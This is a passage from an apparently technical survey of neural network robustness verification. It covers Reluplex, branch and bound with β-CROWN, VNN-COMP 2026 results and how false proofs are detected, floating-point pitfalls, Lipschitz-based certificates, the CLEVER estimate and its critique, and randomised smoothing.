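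Reluplex is an SMT solver that extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. In the previous section's example, the linear constraints allow the second neuron to have an input of 0.5 and an output of 0.65, with a margin of −0.05. Correcting the output to 0.5 raises the margin to 0.1, which violates the condition that the margin be at most zero, so the solver has to change something else. If such corrections don't satisfy all the constraints, the solver splits the problem, treating the ReLU as on in one branch and off in the other. It often needs few such splits.

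Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They reported that it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier exact methods could. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds each, though on different hardware.

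The other common translation is a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output h. The program adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. If a = 0, the first and third force h to be zero. The solver searches over the values of the switches.

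If we let the switch take any value between 0 and 1, we get back the triangle from linear relaxation. In the example, the false output of 0.65 corresponds to a = 0.5, an impossible state in which the neuron is half on and half off.

Good values for l and u make the search much easier because they tighten the triangle and show that some neurons need no switch. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN combines limits from α-CROWN with a mixed-integer formulation that Vincent Tjeng and colleagues published in 2019.

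### Branch and bound

General solvers search over cases internally. Most of the best current verifiers control the search themselves and use fast linear bounds for each case. This approach is called branch and bound, and it works as follows:

1. Run an attack. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, stop with a proof.
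3. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and split the perturbation set into the inputs that turn it on and the inputs that turn it off.
4. Compute a bound for each part. Discard any part with a positive bound, because it cannot contain a counterexample.
5. Pick one of the remaining parts and go back to step 3. Stop when no parts remain, when a counterexample turns up, or when time runs out.

In the worked example, the margin is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1, with x₁ between 0.6 and 1.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.9. Only the neuron with input x₁ − x₂ is unstable, so the verifier splits on the sign of that input.

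| Part | Margin or linear bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set, before splitting | 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.34375 | −0.05 |
| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₂ − 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 | 0.6 |

Both parts have positive bounds, so the prediction is robust at ε = 0.4, which linear relaxation alone could not prove. The smaller of the two bounds, 0.1, is also the true minimum. One split was enough because the neuron is linear in each part, so the triangle relaxation is no longer necessary.

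If the bound on a part is positive, the verifier discards that part and doesn't need to split it further. Fixing one neuron also narrows the limits on neurons in later layers, and some of those become stable without a split. The number of parts that remain depends on which neuron the verifier picks. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a program, NeVer2, that picks by looking for unstable neurons in early layers or by comparing the areas of the neurons' relaxations.

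Verifiers can also reuse results from finished parts. If one neuron being on and another being off is enough to close a part, whatever the other neurons do, the verifier can skip every later part with the same pair of states. NeuralSAT, another competition entrant, adapts this technique from logic solvers. α,β-CROWN derives cutting planes from finished parts to tighten the bounds on the others.

A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. In the example, halving the range of x₁ gives a bound of 0.1 for the upper half, where no neuron is unstable, but exactly 0 for the lower half. Halving the lower half gives bounds of 0.04 and 0.08, which completes the proof with three parts instead of two. This method works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but images with thousands of pixels have too many ranges to divide. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, splits inputs on small problems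 and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how it is built as well as on the function it computes. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 2 and 4, so the neuron is stable and outputs z. We can replace it with 3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z), which also equals z but contains two unstable neurons. One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, makes networks harder to verify by destabilising neurons in this general way without changing what the networks compute. Slow verification therefore does not necessarily mean that the input is close to changing class.

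Splitting is complete for ReLU networks because each neuron has only two linear pieces. A sigmoid is curved everywhere, so a finite number of splits can tighten its bounds but never make them exact.

### β-CROWN

The bound of 0.6 in the table is lower than it needs to be. It comes from x = (0.6, 0.1), where x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, but that part of the split only contains inputs with x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The verifier used the split to simplify the neuron but still minimised over the whole perturbation set.

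A linear program could enforce the condition, but solving one for every part is slow. β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the condition into backward substitution. In this part, x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the margin cannot raise it, provided that β is at least zero. Therefore

m ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 + β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 + β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ − 0.1.

With β = 0, the lowest value is still 0.6. With β = 1, x₂ cancels and the bound is 2x₁ − 0.1, which is at least 1.1, the true minimum for this part.

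Every β of zero or more gives a valid bound, just as every lower slope between 0 and 1 does in α-CROWN. The program adjusts both the slopes (α) and β with gradients, which is why the combined method is called α,β-CROWN. It can process many parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

The example didn't need the extra term, since 0.6 was already positive. Other networks do. Take the margin 2ReLU(x) − x + 0.1, with x between −1 and 1. It equals |x| + 0.1 and is never below 0.1. With the neuron on, the formula is x + 0.1, and with the neuron off it is −x + 0.1. If the verifier minimises each formula over the whole range, it gets −0.9 both times, and it has no neurons left to split. Subtracting βx in the first part and adding it in the second, with β = 1, gives the correct bound of 0.1 in both. (In this tiny case, a lower slope of 0.5 would have given the same bound without a split, but slopes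 alone are not enough in general.)

Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the best values of β give the exact minimum for each part. If no input produces a part's combination of neuron states, the bound can rise without limit and the verifier discards that part.

### What splitting added in the 2026 competition

The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same problems, using cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. Many properties concern robustness around an image, and others concern aircraft advisories, power grids or database software. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

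A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer costs 150, and no answer scores zero. One error therefore cancels 15 correct answers. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best program gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. Ladner and colleagues report these results for five of the thirteen programs:

| Program | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of instances solved |
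|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is one of the competition's organisers, built Vibecheck over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding agent that wrote much of the tool. It combines known techniques, including optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It came within 3% of the winner's score and received no penalties for wrong answers.

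SuperSimple, a verifier that doesn't split cases, runs a gradient attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither produces a proof. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. So α,β-CROWN's more elaborate search mostly helps with inputs that are robust but hard to certify.

These percentages partly depend on how the designers chose the instances. For two image benchmarks, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple proved nothing on either, while α,β-CROWN produced 127 proofs on one and 139 on the other. On a malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 instances that α,β-CROWN did, so splitting was almost unnecessary. ACAS Xu, which uses its original set of properties, falls in between, with 54 proofs for SuperSimple and 139 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting,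 because α,β-CROWN used cutting planes and a graphics processor, and SuperSimple used neither.

With time limits of seconds to minutes for most instances, even the winner left about 6% unsolved.

### How wrong answers come to light

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check, and for most competition instances nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one program claims a proof and another produces a counterexample, the organisers test the counterexample. If it is valid, the program that claimed the proof loses 150 points. If no program finds a counterexample, a false proof earns the same 10 points as a correct one.

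A program can get substantial credit in the competition without proving anything. SobolBox, one of the entrants, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it twice. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it got credit for nine proofs, while no other program got credit for more than eight. Similarly, ACT got credit for all 200 instances of a transformer benchmark on which α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most inputs with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably have gone unnoticed.

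The official error counts can therefore miss some false proofs, but they also include missing or invalid counterexamples along with wrong answers. Agate had 955 errors, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. The other five programs had none. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, which is unrelated to how the program computes bounds.

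About 70% of all the errors occurred on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the benchmark's 1,080 instances but had 86 errors. The penalties for these errors exceeded the points for its correct answers, so its score on the benchmark was zero.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the worked example, the robust radius is 0.45, so a proof at ε = 0.4499 is valid. With a tolerance of 0.0001, an input at a distance of 0.45, where the margin is zero, would also have passed as a counterexample.

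Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since an output very close to the boundary can fall on either side depending on how the software rounds.

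SoundnessBench tests directly for false proofs, using networks with counterexamples planted so that ordinary gradient attacks are unlikely to find them. A verifier that claims a proof on one of these instances is demonstrably wrong. On the benchmark's 60 instances in 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39, and SuperSimple's attack found none.

Both programs also proved 14 other instances. α,β-CROWN had one error, which put it behind Vibecheck on this benchmark even though it solved six more instances. NeuralSAT had eight errors. The published counts don't show whether these errors were false proofs or invalid counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so the error by its program suggests that the benchmark wasn't fitted to that program. Passing 60 instances on two small networks is limited evidence that a verifier is sound on other networks.

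A check that takes less computation is to run the network on sample inputs and compare every neuron's value with the limits the verifier computed. A value outside its limits means the verifier has made an error. ACT includes such a check. Like an attack, it can find errors but cannot show that there are none.

Some errors come from software that the verifier relies on. The verifier Marabou came third in 2024, but the α,β-CROWN team then discovered that it was unsound on transformer networks. For these networks, Marabou passes the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. A solution to the problem is a counterexample, so Marabou reports a proof if Gurobi declares that no solution exists. Brix and colleagues report that Gurobi could do so where counterexamples were expected.

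### Real arithmetic and deployed code

The bounds and proofs so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds the result of nearly every operation. In the common 64-bit format, the numbers just above 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again. Suppose one layer computes x + 10¹⁶ and the next subtracts 10¹⁶. The exact result is x, but the computer returns 0 for every x between 0 and 1. A verifier that simplifies the formula to x before computing bounds would prove properties of a network that uses x, while the deployed network uses 0.

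Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, but someone who supplies a network to be certified could include them on purpose. Smaller differences arise in any network. The order of addition affects rounding, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit in 64-bit arithmetic, and different processors may add a neuron's inputs in different orders. If the margin is close enough to zero, two machines running the same network on the same image can predict different classes.

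Rounding can therefore undermine a certificate by making the verifier's bound too high or by making the deployed network behave differently from its mathematical definition.

The usual remedy for errors in the verifier's bounds is outward rounding. The program rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the interval always contains the exact value. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness for calculations on ordinary processors. Reluplex is exact in theory, but Katz and colleagues list the use of floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, among the details crucial to its speed.

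Outward rounding covers the deployed network only if the verifier also accounts for every rounding step the network performs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software, and proposes verifying the code that runs. It evaluates eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 new test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. A proof at this level has to cover the order of operations and the number format, so it may not hold for the same network compiled for a different processor.

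For ordinary networks, a simple precaution is to require a margin well above zero. If the verifier proves a minimum margin of 0.1, rounding errors of around a millionth are unlikely to matter. But this gives no guarantee for a network built to magnify rounding errors, and it doesn't help much in measuring the robust radius exactly, because the minimum margin approaches zero as ε approaches that radius. In the worked example, the minimum margin is only 0.0000002 at ε = 0.4499999, which is less than two rounding steps for a 32-bit number just above 1. Rounding therefore mainly affects the last digits of an exact radius, which would matter for ranking only between inputs whose radii are almost equal.

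### Proofs that a separate program can check

If a verifier produced a proof of its result, a separate program could check the proof without repeating the search. Omri Isac and colleagues published a method for generating such proofs in 2022, and Hai Duong and colleagues, who develop NeuralSAT, have since worked on producing and checking them.

For the worked example, the record would list only the split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and each part's margin formula and lower bound. A checker has to confirm that the two parts cover the whole perturbation set, that the formulas match the network, and that the bounds follow from the formulas. It can do this with exact fractions, without rounding.

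The search for a proof can still use fast, imprecise arithmetic, because any allowed α and β give a valid bound. Rounding errors in the search can make the bound looser but not invalid, so only the final calculation has to be exact. The checker can also be much simpler than the verifier, which makes it easier to inspect and even to prove correct. Tobler and colleagues gave such a proof for another type of certifier.

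A proof has to cover every part that the verifier closed, so the computation it requires grows with the search, and a difficult input can produce a very large number of parts. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for claims that a property holds, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Such a requirement would expose false proofs even where no program can find a counterexample. It would not by itself guarantee that the property holds for the deployed code, because a proof checked with exact fractions is still about real arithmetic unless it also accounts for the network's rounding.

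## Certificates from bounds on how fast the output can change

The methods so far compute new bounds for each input and each ε. A Lipschitz constant can replace most of that work with a single number for the whole network. It is an upper limit on how much a function's output changes per unit of change in its input. If the margin m has a Lipschitz constant L, then for every altered input x′,

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L‖x′ − x‖,

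where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change. The right-hand side stays positive while the change is smaller than m(x)/L. The method therefore certifies the prediction out to a radius of at least

m(x)/L,

the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the margin.

The value of L depends on the norm used to measure the input change. Where the margin is smooth, moving the input by δ changes the margin by the dot product of δ and the gradient at some point along the way. Hölder's inequality limits the size of that product to ‖gradient‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. L is therefore the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient for ℓ∞ changes, the largest ℓ∞ norm for ℓ1 changes, and the largest ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 changes. A ReLU network has no gradient at its bends, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved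 that the certificate still holds if slopes in each direction replace the gradient.

The network in the worked example has the margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1. Its gradient is (0, 2) if both neurons are on, (1, 1) if only the first is on, (−1, 1) if only the second is on, and (0, 0) if both are off. The largest ℓ1 norm of these gradients is 2, so the exact Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ changes is 2. At A = (1, 0.5) the margin is 0.9, so the certified radius is 0.9/2 = 0.45. This equals the robust radius because the margin can fall at the full rate of 2 all the way to the boundary. If it fell more slowly, the certified radius would be smaller than the robust radius, even with the exact constant.

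### Multiplying the layers

A large network has too many combinations of neuron states to list, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard. The usual substitute is an upper bound, calculated as a product with one factor per layer. Tobler and colleagues set out the proof. When we subtract one output of a linear layer from another, the biases cancel, so the layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its operator norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any vector. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the whole network multiplies distances by at most the product of the operator norms.

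For ℓ∞ changes, the operator norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights into one neuron. In the worked network, this is 2 for both the first layer and the margin formula, so the product is 4 and the certified radius at A is 0.225. This radius is valid but only half the robust radius. Interval bounds, which also treat the layers separately, gave the same figure.

The product is loose because each factor is the most its layer can stretch any input, and the direction stretched most can differ from layer to layer. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two values by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together the layers leave both values unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each has a norm of 10, so the product is 100. Five such pairs in sequence still have a true constant of 1, but the bound grows to ten billion.

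The looseness disappears when a layer stretches every direction equally. In the ℓ2 norm, the example network's first layer multiplies the length of every input change by √2. The margin formula also has norm √2, so their product is 2, the exact ℓ2 constant.

With many classes, each pair has its own margin. Tobler and colleagues compute a separate constant for each pair by multiplying the norms of the earlier layers by the length of the difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer. Many other certifiers use one constant L for the whole vector of scores. Under the ℓ2 norm, one score can fall while another rises, so their difference can change by up to √2·L per unit of change in the input, and the certified radius is m(x)/(√2·L).

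### Networks built to have a constant of 1

A better estimate of L would not give an ordinary network useful certificates. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, the ordinary network's margin fell to zero at an average rate of roughly 146 per unit of distance, so any valid L must be at least that large. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1, known as 1-Lipschitz networks, and train them to produce large margins.

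Most of these designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the ℓ2 length of every vector. A simple example is a reflection, which reverses the part of the input that lies along a chosen nonzero vector v and leaves the rest unchanged. With v = (1, 1), the input (3, 4) becomes (−4, −3), which also has length 5. Training can adjust v freely, and the layer remains orthogonal. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that reverses several directions at once, called a BRO layer, in a network called BRONet.

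Brau and colleagues describe two other approaches. One adds a penalty to the training objective for weights that are not orthogonal, which brings the constant close to 1 but doesn't guarantee it. The other starts with orthogonal weights and keeps them orthogonal at every training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes this second approach in a network with up to 2 billion parameters. The network combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its values by one position, which rearranges the values without changing the length of the vector they form.

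The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. A ReLU has a constant of 1, but it removes any change to a negative input, which makes the product of the layers' constants a loose bound again. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort their values in pairs, and LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some of its values. Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite constant. It multiplies values computed from the input by weights that also depend on the input, so its rate of change has no upper limit, like the slope of x². Replacements with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

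Certifying an input to a 1-Lipschitz network requires only one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network). Because the Lipschitz constant is already known and holds everywhere, the tester can subtract the second-highest score from the highest to get the margin, then divide by √2 to get the certified ℓ2 radius. A margin of 0.34 certifies a radius of about 0.24. The tester doesn't need a search or a separate calculation for each ε.

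The network has to learn large margins during training. An ordinary network can double all its margins by doubling the weights in its last layer, but this also doubles L and leaves the certified radii unchanged, and a 1-Lipschitz network cannot do it at all. One training method penalises any image whose margin for the true class is below √2·ε. Another adds an artificial class that scores √2·ε above the runner-up, so an input has a certificate at ε only if its predicted class beats the artificial one. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the second method for networks whose L is not fixed at 1, and multiplied the offset by L. Training this way reduced the bound on L by several orders of magnitude compared with ordinary networks.

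### Results and the cost in accuracy

Hu and colleagues report the following results on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last three columns give certified accuracy. Some training sets also included images from a generative model.

| Network | Generated images | Standard accuracy | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
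| LipNeXt | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Network with BRO layers | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These are small changes. An ℓ2 distance of 36/255 allows one colour value to move by 36 steps on the 255-step scale, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to move by about 0.65 of a step each. Generated images helped most at the larger radii, raising the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt of fixed size from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255.

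ImageNet is much harder. The table below includes LiResNet, an earlier network, because Hu and colleagues give no BRONet result at ε = 1.

| Network | Parameters | ε (ℓ2) | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
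| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, but its certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 is only half a percentage point higher. However, BRONet was trained with generated images, and without them its certified accuracy was 37.6%. LipNeXt's gain is larger at ε = 1, but it still certifies fewer than a quarter of the images at that radius.

Limiting how fast a network's output can change considerably lowers its standard accuracy. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, reached 70.6% on ImageNet in Weng and colleagues' 2018 experiments, while the constrained network LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, reached 57.0%.

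A network can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without losing accuracy, since dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions. However, the resulting margins are tiny, and training a network to have large margins lowers its accuracy. The two LipNeXt models in the table have the same design and size, but the one trained for ε = 1 has a standard accuracy 16 points lower than the one trained for ε = 36/255. Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every training image a large margin. Their training objective therefore puts less weight on images whose margins are already large enough.

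The certificates also depend on the constant really being 1. LipNeXt uses an approximate formula to update its matrices, restores exact orthogonality only once per pass through the training data, and trains with 16-bit numbers. Brau and colleagues point out that whether its constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. Lai and colleagues found that one earlier type of orthogonal layer could lose orthogonality during training, even with 64-bit numbers.

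Certifiers that measure the norms after training can also make errors. A common algorithm, power iteration, approaches a layer's ℓ2 norm from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the norm from above. The false MNIST certificates at ε = 1.58 mentioned earlier came from a programming error that appears when weights are small. Tobler and colleagues triggered it by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling them in the next. This barely affected the true constant, but the certifier computed a far smaller one. They found adversarial examples within the certified distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

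### Global and local constants

The constants so far are global, meaning they hold for every input. The steepest region anywhere determines a global constant, even if that region is far from x. A local constant L holds only for inputs within some distance R of x. It can be much smaller, but it doesn't bound how fast the output changes beyond R, so the certified radius is the smaller of m(x)/L and R.

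At the input (−1, 0) in the worked network, both neurons are off and m is −0.1, so the network predicts the other class with a margin of 0.1. The global ℓ∞ constant of 2 certifies a radius of 0.05. But we can prove with interval bounds that both neurons stay off for any change smaller than 0.5. For R just below 0.5, the local constant is therefore zero and the certified radius is R, which is close to the robust radius of 0.55. If we choose R slightly above 0.5, the region includes inputs where a neuron is on, so the local constant rises to 2 and the certified radius falls back to 0.05.

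A local constant has to be calculated for each input, whereas a global constant is calculated once and every input's margin is divided by it. Certificates from a global constant therefore rank inputs in the same order as their margins. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* reports higher certified accuracy with global constants than an earlier method achieved with local ones, apparently because the global constant was a better training target.

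### Estimating the constant by sampling

Weng and colleagues proposed a way to estimate local constants for large networks that nobody had designed for certification. Their score is called CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. For an input x and one rival class, the calculation is as follows:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R of x, and compute the gradient of the margin over that rival at each point.
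2. Record the largest gradient norm, using the dual norm.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its upper end, a.
5. Divide the margin by a. If the result is larger than R, use R instead.

The fourth step relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big random samples. Under general conditions, the distribution of such maxima approaches one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Its cumulative distribution is

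G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 above a,

where b and c set its scale and shape. The estimate a can be higher than any gradient norm in the sample, which is the advantage over simply taking the largest one. To cover all rivals, the tester repeats the procedure for each and keeps the lowest score. With the settings in the paper, each rival takes 512,000 gradients.

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances at which a strong attack succeeded. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the average ℓ2 score for a randomly chosen rival was 0.466, and the attack's average distance was 0.595. But for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on how the researchers chose the rival, the score was higher than the attack's distance, so an adversarial example lay inside the supposedly safe radius. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. On the two other ImageNet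 networks, the share of such images was at most 4%.

The fitted distribution matched the sampled maxima well on nearly all images, according to a standard statistical test. But the test uses only the sampled gradients, so it cannot detect a steep region that the sampling missed. In the worked network, with R = 0.6, the gradient is zero throughout the square around (−1, 0) except in two corners that make up about 2.8% of its area. Ten random points would miss both corners about three times in four. Every sampled gradient would then be zero, and the score would be 0.6, although the prediction can change at a distance just above 0.55. A thousand points would almost certainly hit a corner here, but an image has thousands of dimensions, and a steep region can occupy a far smaller share of the space.

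### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Gradient masking, which deprives attacks of useful gradients, also misleads CLEVER, as Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. An ordinary, fragile network can be modified to round each pixel value to one of 255 levels before processing it. This hardly affects the predictions, and adversarial examples still exist. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

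A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so the theory behind CLEVER does not apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function then has a finite constant, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as we like. He added that a similar failure can happen by accident, for instance when a computer rounds a very small gradient to zero. The program gives no warning, so a tester cannot tell from a high score whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

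Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step and can work around it. The program keeps the rounding when it runs the network, but computes gradients as if the rounding left its input unchanged. In a test on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer network, masking no longer raised the score. For random rival classes, the average was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 with images reduced to 3 bits per colour, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Weng, Zhang and colleagues also argued that CLEVER avoids one source of vanishing gradients by using raw class scores instead of probabilities, and that sampling many random points makes it likely to escape small regions with misleading gradients.

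The reply deals with the staircase when the tester knows it is there, a case where Goodfellow had already allowed that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates. It does not answer his more basic point that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

A certificate requires a constant at least as large as the true maximum slope. The largest slope in a sample can never exceed that maximum and may be far below it. Fitting a distribution can raise the estimate, but there is no proof that the increase is enough. If the estimate at A were 1.5 instead of 2, the radius would be 0.6, although the prediction can change just beyond 0.45. More samples make such an error less likely on many networks, but without a proven limit on how far the estimate can fall below the maximum, they don't even give a certificate that holds with a stated probability. The same caution applies to CertPri, a later method that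 uses extreme value estimates to rank test inputs.

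## Certificates from random noise

Building a small Lipschitz constant into a network restricts its layers and lowers its accuracy. Randomised smoothing puts no restriction on the network. It takes any classifier f, known as the base classifier, and certifies a second classifier g that decides by a vote. To classify an input x, g adds random noise to x many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. In symbols,

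g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest,

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every input value. The probability P(f(x + η) = c) is the vote share of class c at x.

The clouds of noisy copies around two nearby inputs mostly overlap, so the vote shares can only change gradually as x changes, even if f changes its answer abruptly from one point to the next.

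### The radius theorem

Suppose that class A has a vote share of at least p_A at x, and that no other class has more than p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g still predicts A after any change whose ℓ2 length is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

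The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Fix a change δ, and suppose we know only that A has vote share p at x. Many base classifiers fit that fact, so we look for the one that gives A the fewest votes at x + δ. To construct it, we assign points to the rival class until they account for a share 1 − p of the noise around x. We start with the points that are most likely under the noise around x + δ, relative to the noise around x. For Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the input towards that boundary by the length of δ leaves A with a vote share of

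Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With more classes, all the rivals together have at most 1 − p of the votes, so no single rival can have more. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the general formula simplifies to the one that most certifiers use:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.99 gives a radius of about 1.16, a share of 0.9 gives 0.64, and a share of 0.6 gives 0.13.

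The smoothing certificate is also a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues point to a later result that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share, as a function of x, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by that constant gives the same radius. Smoothing therefore gives a known global Lipschitz constant for any base network. At a fixed σ, ranking inputs by certified radius is the same as ranking them by vote share.

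No method can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary can produce the same shares and change its answer just beyond R. For a linear classifier, the radius is exact. With the earlier toy margin 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.8, the input (0.5, 0.3) lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.4/√10, or about 0.126, from the boundary. Smoothing changes none of this classifier's predictions, and with exact vote shares the formula gives this same distance for every σ.

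For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f predicts B between −0.6 and 0.6 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, about 55% of the noisy copies land outside that interval, where f predicts A. At any other x, the share is higher. So g predicts A everywhere and its robust radius is infinite, but the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.12 at x = 0.

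### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network, so the certifier estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of x, typically 100, and note the most common class.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the class's true vote share, so that p exceeds the true share with probability at most α.
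4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

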